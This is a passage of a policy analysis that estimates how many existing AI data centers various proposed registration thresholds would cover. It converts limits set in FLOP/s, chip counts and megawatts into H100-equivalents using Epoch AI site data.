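# How Many Existing Data Centers Would Proposed AI Registration Thresholds Catch?

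## What a registration threshold is and why its reach is hard to count

A registration threshold for AI computing is the size at or above which a computing site's owner or operator must enter it in an official registry. Several proposals since 2023 would create such a registry under a national government or an international body, and they set their thresholds in different units, such as operations per second and megawatts. A threshold's reach is the number of existing sites and companies that would have to register. No published study appears to compare the reach of the different proposals, so anyone who wants those numbers has to estimate them.

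### What the buildings hold and what registration requires

Congress defined a data center in a 2007 energy law as a facility that mainly contains equipment to process, store and transmit digital information. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* puts the reported number in operation in the United States at over 5,000, many of which do general work for banks, hospitals, telephone companies and government offices. The key equipment in an AI data center is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU that does the arithmetic for training and running models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, owners pack these chips closely into racks the size of fridges because that is cheap and efficient, but it produces intense heat. Less than half of the electricity reaches the chips, and cooling takes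 a good part of the rest. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, is at the top of the range. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that, when complete, it will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion.

Registration would require the owner of a covered data center to give the government a few facts about it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power (quoted in Oladimeji, *Biden orders companies to report large compute deployments to US gov*, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have required companies to describe their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming,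 which means testing a model for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). Registration is a lighter duty than licensing because the owner informs the government but does not need its permission.

### Three units and the rankings they give

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the peak speed of a chip or of a whole site. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) as on 16-bit numbers (FP16), so a threshold that omits the format is ambiguous by about a factor of two. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is 1.979 × 10^15 FP8 operations per second, the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site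 of 100,000 H100e has the same peak speed as 100,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

A limit on the number of chips treats slow and fast chips alike, though it sounds easier to apply. Under a 30,000-chip limit, an owner of 50,000 H100s would register, but an owner of 25,000 chips that each run twice as fast would not, even though the two have the same computing capacity. It can also be unclear what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two of its B200 processors, so one common type of server can be counted as having either 36 chips or 72. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that people in the industry who quote a number of GB200 chips in such servers usually mean the B200s.

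Megawatts measure electrical capacity, and the difficulty is deciding which equipment to include. IT power is the capacity that serves the computers alone. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times as much. Epoch AI lists 99 large AI data centers worldwide, with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. The difference matters most for sites close to a limit. With 80 MW of IT power, an efficient site has about 96 MW of facility power and a less efficient one 112 MW, so a limit of 100 MW of facility power would cover only the less efficient site. Average electricity consumption over a year is usually 60–80% of capacity.

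Epoch AI's 2026 estimates for the five largest sites show how far the choice of unit can reorder a list.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

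Two registration thresholds can catch the same number of data centers but not the same ones. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. That works out to about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,240 at Abilene. Of Epoch AI's 99 sites, a hypothetical threshold of 900 MW of IT power would catch only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, while one of 900,000 H100e would catch only Colossus 2 and Abilene.

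### Sites, clusters and the companies behind them

A site is one or more nearby buildings that count as a single data center. Epoch AI's definition requires the buildings to share a hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, to be less than 10 km apart. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one job. A site often doesn't correspond to one cluster, because its buildings may not share a network and a single building can hold several clusters. A data center may also involve three separate companies: the chip owner, the operator that runs the building, and the user that does the computing, often on rented chips.

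A hypothetical campus shows why a registry has to distinguish between sites, clusters, chip owners, operators and users. Alder, a property company, operates three buildings on one plot. Birch, a cloud company, owns 60,000 H100s in two of the buildings, networked as one cluster. Cedar, another cloud company, keeps 20,000 H100s in the third building as a separate cluster and rents them by the hour to hundreds of small customers. Dune, an AI developer, rents all of Birch's cluster to train a model. The campus is one site of 80,000 H100e with two clusters, two chip owners, one operator and hundreds of users.

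A limit of 70,000 H100e per site would cover the campus, but the same limit per cluster or per chip owner would cover nothing there. A limit of 50,000 would cover Birch's cluster under all three definitions, but the law would still have to name who files. Alder knows the electrical capacity but perhaps not which chips its tenants have installed. Birch knows the chips but may know little about the model, and Dune knows the model but owns none of the hardware. A registry meant to identify who could train a powerful system would need to include Dune, but the rule would be easiest to enforce if Alder had to file, because its buildings cannot move.

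At some real sites, the owner and the user are different companies. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of Stargate Abilene and OpenAI as its user, and Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic as its user. Official definitions of a site can also differ from Epoch AI's. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has drafted a survey that would treat several buildings as one campus if they share power and cooling systems (reported by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026). Two Amazon buildings 5 km apart with separate substations would be one site under Epoch AI's rule of thumb and probably two under the EIA's draft.

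### What goes wrong when a registry is too small or too large

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal aimed to find out, mainly for national defense, what the most advanced AI systems could do and how well their makers protected them. It used size as a proxy because officials care about sites that could train a powerful model, and large computing capacity is the part of that ability they can measure from outside.

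A threshold set just below the size of the finished Abilene campus would miss many sites that could repeat the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. Whether the smaller sites should be on a registry in 2026, when far stronger models are in public use, is a policy question separate from how many of them exist.

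Setting the threshold too low also creates burdens, and the EIA's draft survey offers a rare official estimate of them. The survey would cover every US data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, about one eight-hundredth of Abilene's IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports the agency's estimate of 1,400 filings and 12,200 hours of work a year, at a total cost of $1,158,268. That is under nine hours and about $830 per filing. The expense is trivial for a company that has spent millions of dollars on equipment, so the complaint about burdening small owners looks weak as long as the form stays short. The complaint would be stronger if the form asked for security plans and test results, as the Commerce Department's would have. The agency's own workload is a more serious concern, because someone has to check 1,400 filings, most of which would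 come from owners with no prospect of training a leading model.

The right size for a threshold also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the leading data centers of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e. All five sites in the table have more than seven times that. A threshold that only the largest sites would have met in 2024 now covers sites well below the top of the list, and a count of the sites it covers goes out of date within months.

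### Why nobody can look the answer up

As of early December 2026, the United States has no official list of AI computing sites by capacity. Several partial lists are on the way, all concerned with electricity. In March the EIA began voluntary pilot surveys and identified 196 companies that operate data centers in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA 2026). In April it told two senators that it planned a mandatory national survey, according to *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The formal proposal followed on November 27 and is open to public comment until January 26, 2027. It does not settle whether filing would be compulsory. The EIA would publish only aggregate results, so nobody outside the agency could use them to find out which sites exceed a given limit.

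The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, signed into law on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026), requires utilities to report their electricity sales to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). These sales figures do not show how many chips a customer has.

PJM, the company that runs the electricity grid in 13 states, is closest to having a true register of large sites. It proposed one in July (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators rejected most of the plan that included it on October 9 (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*), but the change in how PJM tracks very large customers survived (Breslin 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Utilities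 will report customers of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒. The list will cover only one region and will sort customers by electrical load, whether or not they run AI chips.

Two House bills would go further. One would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other would have the EIA collect and publish data centers' ownership, energy use and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day, as Edwards (2026) reported in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*. Published ownership records would make it much easier to count companies. Neither bill is law, and both lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

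Companies fill little of the gap. Some disclose figures, as Crusoe did when it published the power capacity and number of GPUs of the Abilene campus it developed, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites. Epoch AI has no direct information on the hardware at most sites and has to infer it. Rental agreements between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret, so a site's user may be unknown even when its size is clear. An older Epoch AI dataset, *GPU Clusters*, lists Chinese systems without names and with rounded specifications. Epoch AI estimates that its current list of data centers includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and says that it misses many sites under 100 MW. The list grew from 13 entries in November 2025, all American, to 99, through more searching as well as more building, so any count based on it needs a date.

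### From a threshold to a count

To estimate a threshold's reach, an estimator first checks its wording for the unit, the number format and whether the limit applies to a site or a cluster. The estimator then converts the various limits to a common scale before choosing the data, because a dataset that is nearly complete for gigawatt campuses may be close to useless at 10 MW. The next step is to count the sites above each limit, and then the companies. One owner may have twenty qualifying sites, and a single site, like Alder's, may involve four companies with some claim to be the one that files. Finally, the estimator corrects for sites missing from the data and for errors in the estimated size of those included.

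## The thresholds that have been proposed

Proposed thresholds for reporting an AI site range from 16 to more than 50,000 H100e, and as of early December 2026 none of them is law. Proposals about dangerous AI mostly set thresholds in computing power, while those about electricity and water set them in megawatts. The wording of a threshold matters as much as the number, because it determines which chips or buildings an owner has to add together and whether existing sites have to report.

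### More than 16 H100e: the MIRI draft treaty

The lowest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit whose researchers think superhuman AI, built with anything like today's methods, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the training of more powerful models. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 total operations and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors would use the register of chips to know where to look.

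The treaty would cover any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e in total if the chips share a location, if the links between machines exceed 25 Gbit/s, or if the owner has networked them to work together. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building, even with no connection between them. Two of these servers would not count, because they total exactly 16. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system would count.

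Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would give an international technical body a register of its country's clusters, with the location, the type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and the connections between them. It would update the register every 90 days. Owners would also have to keep the chips in declared facilities that inspectors can visit, a much heavier duty than registration alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments find the chips through mandatory reporting, distributors' sales records and interviews with technicians who know data center construction.

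They chose 16 partly because of how long training would take. At half their peak FP8 speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with that many unregistered chips could reach the level that requires approval but would struggle to reach the banned level. The limit also spares hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. However, small clusters are harder to find. The researchers think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to locate. They expect clusters of 16 to be a challenge already, and accept that the limit might still have to fall to 8.

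The argument from training time weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100e today would have to fall to about 5 H100e after one year and under 2 after two years to have the same effect. Two H100e is less than one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. This is a large part of why their treaty also bans research into better training methods. A registry without such a ban could not rely on the 16 H100e limit for long.

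No government has proposed the treaty. Its drafters call their numbers guesses and see no political will for it yet. They also outline a gradual version, in which governments would declare data centers above 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

### From half a megawatt to 50 megawatts

State legislators have proposed some of the lowest megawatt thresholds. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) collects 17 bills from 15 states as of March 15. One of them, California's AB 1577, would cover any facility with at least 500 kW of installed IT capacity. The owner would send the state's Energy Commission monthly figures and the site's address, total electrical capacity and IT capacity. The definition is unusually clear because it specifies IT power. But the bill would cover every kind of data center,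 including a bank's server hall, and the commission would publish only anonymous, combined figures. The EIA's draft survey has the same drawbacks for counting AI sites.

The best-known federal bill with a megawatt threshold would ban construction and sets the threshold at 20 MW. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, on March 25, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on many matters, including government approval of AI products before release and local consent to new sites. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version from June, defines an AI data center the same way.

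That definition adds together everything that one company and its affiliates own or operate on one site or on connected sites. The combined site qualifies if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also qualifies if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it either uses liquid cooling for its hardware or can deliver 20 kW to a single rack.

A site needs to meet only one of the two tests, so 20 MW is not a minimum size. A 5 MW site that runs a popular chatbot could well be operating AI "at scale", and nobody can count such sites until a regulator or a court settles what the phrase means. An estimator can count sites above 20 MW, but some of them do no AI work, such as a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. The rack condition excludes few AI sites, because a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW and a rack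 built for two of them qualifies. The bill also doesn't specify whether the 20 MW refers to IT power or facility power, although "total peak power load" reads more like facility power.

Neither version would require owners to register. Instead, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its financing, energy and water use, emissions, noise and wages, among other things. The department could subpoena owners and inspect sites. Because the definition includes existing sites, the department would have to identify those too, and the result would come close to a public register. The reports would not have to include the number of chips or their speed.

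Senator Mark Warner's bill from July is much closer to a registry. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), which the law firm King & Spalding lists as S. 5054, would cover data centers with power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI. Operators of existing sites would have 180 days to file a first disclosure and would then report every year. The federal government would publish the reports, and an operator who knowingly failed to file would face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day.

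The reports would include each site's peak demand and its power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole facility's energy use to its computers' energy use. Anyone could then estimate IT power by dividing the peak by the ratio. For example, a peak of 60 MW and a ratio of 1.2 imply about 50 MW. The limit itself is ambiguous because the bill does not define "power demand". A 35 MW site would be above the limit at its peak but might be below it on average.

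Colorado's SB 26-102, also in Caltech's collection, would leave out most existing sites. It would apply to a new data center with a peak load above 30 MW, or to several new ones with a combined peak load above 60 MW, but to existing data centers only if they add that much. A 200 MW campus that did not expand would not have to report. Operators that qualified would file each year from June 2028, and the state would make the information public.

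The highest megawatt limit is 50 MW, the same as PJM's figure for large customers. It comes from the environmental reporting bill that Broadband Breakfast covered. The bill, from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer, would send the reports to the Environmental Protection Agency.

### 10^20 operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the best-known computing threshold in October 2023. It applied to a set of machines in a single data center, connected by links of more than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. The order gave no reason for the figure, but it fits the order's other main threshold, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

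The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, kept the 10^20 threshold and raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. Machines would count together if they were "transitively connected", meaning joined by a chain of fast links, even without a direct link. Two buildings with a fast enough connection could therefore count as one cluster.

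The higher link speed probably has little effect on the count. Clusters of H100s commonly use 400 Gbit/s links, which pass both limits. Many clusters of the older A100 chip use 200 Gbit/s links and would pass only the order's limit, but few if any of them are large enough to reach 10^20.

The rule counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. These details help with estimates, but the rule does not specify a number format. Birch, the hypothetical cloud company with 60,000 H100s in one cluster, would have to report if its peak speed were measured in FP8 (1.19 × 10^20 operations per second) but not if it were measured in FP16 (0.59 × 10^20).

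The duty would apply to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, so a cluster abroad could count. Each quarter they would email the department about any qualifying cluster or training run, including those planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. That is more than 300 hours a year per company, compared with under nine hours per filing in the EIA's survey.

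It is less clear whether the rule would have covered clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the rule covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Under a literal reading, a company that had bought its chips years earlier and added nothing since would have nothing to report. But the department's explanation of the rule includes companies that "have developed" large clusters, and that explanation is probably the better guide to what officials intended.

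The rule was still a proposal when the order requiring it was revoked in January 2025, and it never took effect. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress also used a threshold of 10^20, for machines in one location, and lapsed the same month.

### Chip counts in the draft export plan

The main recent example of thresholds set by number of chips is a Commerce Department draft on exports. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on March 5, 2026 that it had several tiers. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer accepted software that stops them from linking into a cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need their government to give assurances to the US government. Installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits from US export officials. For 200,000 or more, the US government was considering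 whether to require foreign countries to invest in American AI data centers or provide security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware gave the tiers in Nvidia GB300 GPUs, which are much faster than H100s, so 100,000 of them would be well over 100,000 H100e. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop the diversion of chips to China but that its license requirements were too broad. The department pulled the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule would have licensed future exports and left existing American sites alone, but its tiers are useful for a count because they show which sizes officials recently thought worth separating.

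### Bills without a size limit for sites

Some bills that resemble registries don't set a data center size that could be used to estimate how many facilities they would cover. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), from Representative LaMonica McIver, would make developers of AI data centers announce the location, the resources needed and the environmental impact 180 days before committing to a site. It defines these data centers by their design and use, and part of a building can qualify. Other bills regulate models. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which a small cluster can reach if it runs for long enough. King & Spalding describe another 2026 bill that would have NIST, a federal standards agency, keep a public registry of the most advanced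 models.

The data center bill that got furthest in autumn 2026, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was about electricity costs. *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the House had passed it by 417 votes to 3. One senator then blocked it, saying it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. As of early December, no bill before Congress appears to require owners to register clusters by computing power. The megawatt bills come closest, and any that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends.

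### Is computing power a good proxy for risk?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, told the Commerce Department that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its risk. It argued that some models trained with a great deal of computing may pose little threat, while better models trained with less could be far more dangerous. It wanted officials to base thresholds on a model's performance and update them as AI improves. The department's own AI Safety Institute had already recommended judging risk by what a model can do.

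Supporters of computing thresholds mostly accept that computing power is an imperfect measure. MIRI (2024), in its comments on the same rule, called training compute "an imperfect proxy". Encode, an AI policy group, thought that computing thresholds were probably the best proxy available and that the department should modify or abandon them as soon as it could. The argument for thresholds is that an official can count chips and look up their speed before the first training run starts. A performance test needs a finished model, and by then someone may have stolen it or put it to harmful use. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to the abilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

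That reply works well for a registry of sites. The think tank's alternative could replace the 10^26 limit on training runs, but a data center has no performance to test in the sense the think tank means. The objection is stronger against leaving any threshold fixed. MIRI warned in its comments that the department might have to lower its thresholds as algorithms improved, to keep catching dangerous models. The department expected its updates to limit how many more companies had to report, which suggests it would raise the thresholds.

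Both positions have merit. If the threefold yearly improvement has continued since October 2023, a cluster at the 10^20 threshold can now do training that would have needed about 27 times as much capacity then. But the largest sites have grown to many times that size, so a list of everyone above 10^20 gives officials less idea of who is in the lead. Which way to move the threshold depends on whether the registry is meant to list everyone who could train a dangerous model or only the leading companies.

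The objection applies to the Sanders bill, which uses megawatts to identify sites whose dangers, in its sponsor's view, come largely from AI itself. It hardly applies to the Warner and Barragán–Beyer bills, whose sponsors want to know about electricity, water and pollution and would measure them directly.

### The limits in order of size

The order below is approximate. To compare thresholds in megawatts with those in operations per second, we assumed 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, as at the largest current sites.

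| Proposal | Limit | What counts together | Who reports | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | More than 16 H100e | Chips in one place, or networked | Governments, to an international body | Nonprofit's draft |
| California AB 1577 | 500 kW of IT power | One facility | Owner, monthly | Bill, pending in mid-March |
| EIA survey | 1 MW of IT power | Buildings that share power and cooling | Data centers | Open for comment until January 26, 2027 |
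| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 and House version) | More than 20 MW plus dense racks or liquid cooling; or AI use "at scale" at any size | Connected sites under one owner or operator | Nobody registers; the Energy Department publishes reports | Bills, not passed |
| Warner bill (S. 5054) | 25 MW of power demand | One data center | Operator, yearly | Bill, not passed |
| Colorado SB 26-102 | More than 30 MW of new peak load, or 60 MW across several sites | New or added load | Operator, yearly | Bill, pending in mid-March |
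| Barragán–Beyer bill | More than 50 MW | One AI data center | AI data centers, yearly | Bill, not passed |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^20 operations per second | One cluster in a single data center, links over 100 Gbit/s | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule (2024) | More than 10^20 operations per second | One cluster, links over 300 Gbit/s | US persons and companies, quarterly | Never took effect |
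| Draft chip export plan (2026) | Tiers at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | One foreign installation or buyer | Exporters, through licenses | Withdrawn March 2026 |

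## Converting FLOP/s, chip counts and megawatts to one scale

Comparing the limits requires a single scale, and H100 equivalents (H100e) are the obvious choice because Epoch AI publishes its site estimates in them. A limit in operations per second can be converted to H100e with one division if the rule specifies the number format. A limit in chips or megawatts can be converted only for a particular type of chip, and the result varies widely between types. For example, a site needs about 36 MW of IT power to reach 10^20 operations per second with one of Google's recent chips, and about 268 MW with a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

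### Four formulas

Epoch AI's method supplies the formulas for all these conversions:

- Performance = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
- H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)
- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Facility power = IT power × 1.2 to 1.4

The speed per chip is the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers. Server power per chip is one chip's share of its server's total power, including the CPUs, memory and network cards. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power of the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and a reference design for Nvidia's GB200 system, and applies it to every type of chip.

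Birch, the hypothetical cloud company, has 60,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for H100 sites imply about 1.275 kW of server power per chip, so Birch needs about 87 MW of IT power (60,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14) and between 105 and 122 MW of facility power.

Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by a default of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These ratios are for peak load, when a site needs the most cooling, so they can be higher than the yearly averages that companies publish. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025. The difference slightly affects any estimate of IT power from the Warner bill's reports. If the site with a 60 MW peak and an average ratio of 1.2 had a ratio of 1.25 on the hottest day, its IT power would be 48 MW instead of 50 MW.

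Few owners disclose how many chips they have, so estimators most often have to apply the formulas in reverse. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's IT power first, infers the chip type from the owner and opening date, and then calculates the number of chips. For non-Nvidia chips, it assumes that each watt of the chip's rated power requires 1.74 watts of IT power, so a 300 W chip accounts for 522 W. The H100e figure at most sites is therefore a power estimate multiplied by a constant for the assumed chip, and an error in the power estimate or the chip type carries through to the result.

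### The number format behind 10^20

In FP16, an H100's peak speed is about 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second, half its FP8 speed, according to Compute Reference's *LLM Inference Optimization*. A limit of 10^20 operations per second is therefore equivalent to about 50,500 H100s in FP8 or about 101,000 in FP16. A site with 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10^20 in FP8, nearly double the limit, but only 0.989 × 10^20 in FP16, about 1% below it.

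The largest sites of mid-2024 were about that size, so the number format alone could have decided whether President Biden's order covered them.

Speeds on data sheets are often another factor of two higher, because Nvidia normally advertises the "sparse" speeds that the Commerce Department's rule excluded. Epoch AI halves these figures because they don't apply to most uses. The advertised FP8 speed of an H100 is 3.958 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and an owner using that number would calculate that only 25,300 chips reach 10^20 FLOP/s.

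A speed that counts sparsity can also be mistaken for a speed in another number format. Doubling the H100's FP16 speed for sparsity gives 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, the same as its FP8 speed without sparsity. If a registration form asks only for a speed, an official can't tell which one the owner meant.

FP8 seems the better reading of the 10^20 limit. Both the order and the rule referred to a machine's speed for AI training, and Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. But a company with 80,000 H100s could argue in good faith for FP16 and stay off the list. The limit's reach would also change if developers trained differently. If they moved to 4-bit numbers, and their chips ran twice as fast on those, the same limit would cover sites half the size. An estimator should count sites using the FP8 limit of 50,500 H100e, then repeat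 the count at the FP16 limit of 101,000 to see how much the format matters.

A smaller problem is that some older chips, such as Nvidia's A100, can do 8-bit operations only on integers. Epoch AI uses a chip's peak 8-bit speed, whether that speed is for integers or floating-point numbers. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would have to count an A100 at its slower 16-bit speed.

### Why chip counts mislead

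Globaia (2026) republished Epoch AI's site estimates as they stood on September 4, including the type and number of chips at each site. Two American sites in that data have almost the same computing capacity. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, has 100,556 H100e, and Meta's site in Gallatin, Tennessee, has 99,545. Papillion uses 446,861 of Google's older TPUs, while Gallatin uses 39,453 Nvidia B300s. Papillion therefore has about 11 times as many chips, and its IT power is 237 MW, compared with 87 MW at Gallatin.

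A limit of 100,000 chips would cover Papillion but not Gallatin. A limit of 200,000 would still miss Gallatin but would cover Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, which has 213,211 of Nvidia's H20 chips. Zhangbei's estimated capacity is 31,885 H100e, a third of Gallatin's, though Epoch AI has revised that estimate sharply. A government that set its limit in chips would focus most on owners of old or slow hardware.

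Limiting the rule to one family of chips doesn't help much, because chips with the same family name can differ by a factor of ten. The average TPU at Papillion is worth 0.23 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 H100e per chip. The number shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter while their total capacity doubled, so the average TPU shipped was about a fifth faster than in the previous quarter.

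A chip count works better when it names a specific model. Tom's Hardware gave the tiers of the withdrawn export plan in GB300s, which Epoch AI counts as B300s. By that count, 100,000 chips are about 252,000 H100e and need about 220 MW of IT power. But the plan would then have needed a conversion for every other chip, which would in effect have made it a limit on computing power.

### The power a site needs to reach 10^20

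The limit of 10^20 operations per second in FP8 is equivalent to 50,531 H100e. Gallatin has 99,545 H100e and 87 MW of IT power, so a site with the same chips would reach the limit at 87 × 50,531 ÷ 99,545, or about 44 MW. The table repeats this calculation for seven sites in Epoch AI's September data.

| Chip | Site | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 | IT power needed for 10^20 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
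| Google TPU v6e | Google Waltham Cross, UK | 0.93 | 54,400 | 36 |
| Nvidia B200 | CoreWeave Norway | 2.53 | 20,000 | 42 |
| Nvidia B300 | Meta Gallatin, US | 2.52 | 20,000 | 44 |
| Nvidia H100 | Meta Hillsboro 2, US | 1.00 | 50,500 | 73 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei Horinger, China | 0.76 | 66,700 | 104 |
| Older Google TPUs | Google Papillion, US | 0.23 | 225,000 | 119 |
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 0.15 | 338,000 | 268 |

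Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Trainium chips, would need about 64 MW to reach the limit, between the figures for the B300 and H100 sites. If the limit is in FP16, the power needed doubles for any chip whose FP16 speed is half its FP8 speed, to 88 MW for B300s.

The last section's ranking of the proposals by size was based on 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, which is right for the largest current sites. Across the table, the ratio ranges from about 190 at Zhangbei to 1,400 at Waltham Cross. Waltham Cross and Hillsboro 2 each have a capacity of about 123,800 H100e, but Waltham Cross has 88 MW of IT power and Hillsboro 2 has 180 MW. A threshold of 100 MW would catch Hillsboro 2 but not Waltham Cross, although the two can do almost the same amount of computing.

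These figures are approximate, because Epoch AI often derived the capacity from the power. Three H100 sites, Hillsboro 2 and two of Microsoft's in San Antonio, all come out at 73 or 74 MW mainly because Epoch AI used the same assumptions for them. At CoreWeave's site in Chester, Virginia, the first building has 22,100 H100s in 27 MW, a ratio that would put the limit at 62 MW. Estimates for a single site also change. Around June, Epoch AI listed Papillion at 80,000 H100e, which with the same power would put the limit at 150 MW instead of 119 MW.

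CoreWeave's Norwegian site has an estimated 50,773 H100e, half a percent above the FP8 limit. The estimate assumes that the chips are B200s and that CoreWeave leases all of a 42 MW building, as it appears to. If CoreWeave left 1 MW empty, the site would fall below the limit.

Facility overhead adds another 20% to 40%, so a site with B300s would reach 10^20 FLOP/s at 53 to 62 MW of facility power, close to the Barragán–Beyer bill's 50 MW limit. At 50 MW, such a site would have 41,000 to 48,000 H100e, just under the FP8 limit. The two limits would catch nearly the same sites if they all used chips bought in the past year. A site with H100s would need 88 to 103 MW to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, so the 50 MW limit would be much stricter.

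### 20 MW and 16 H100e in the other units

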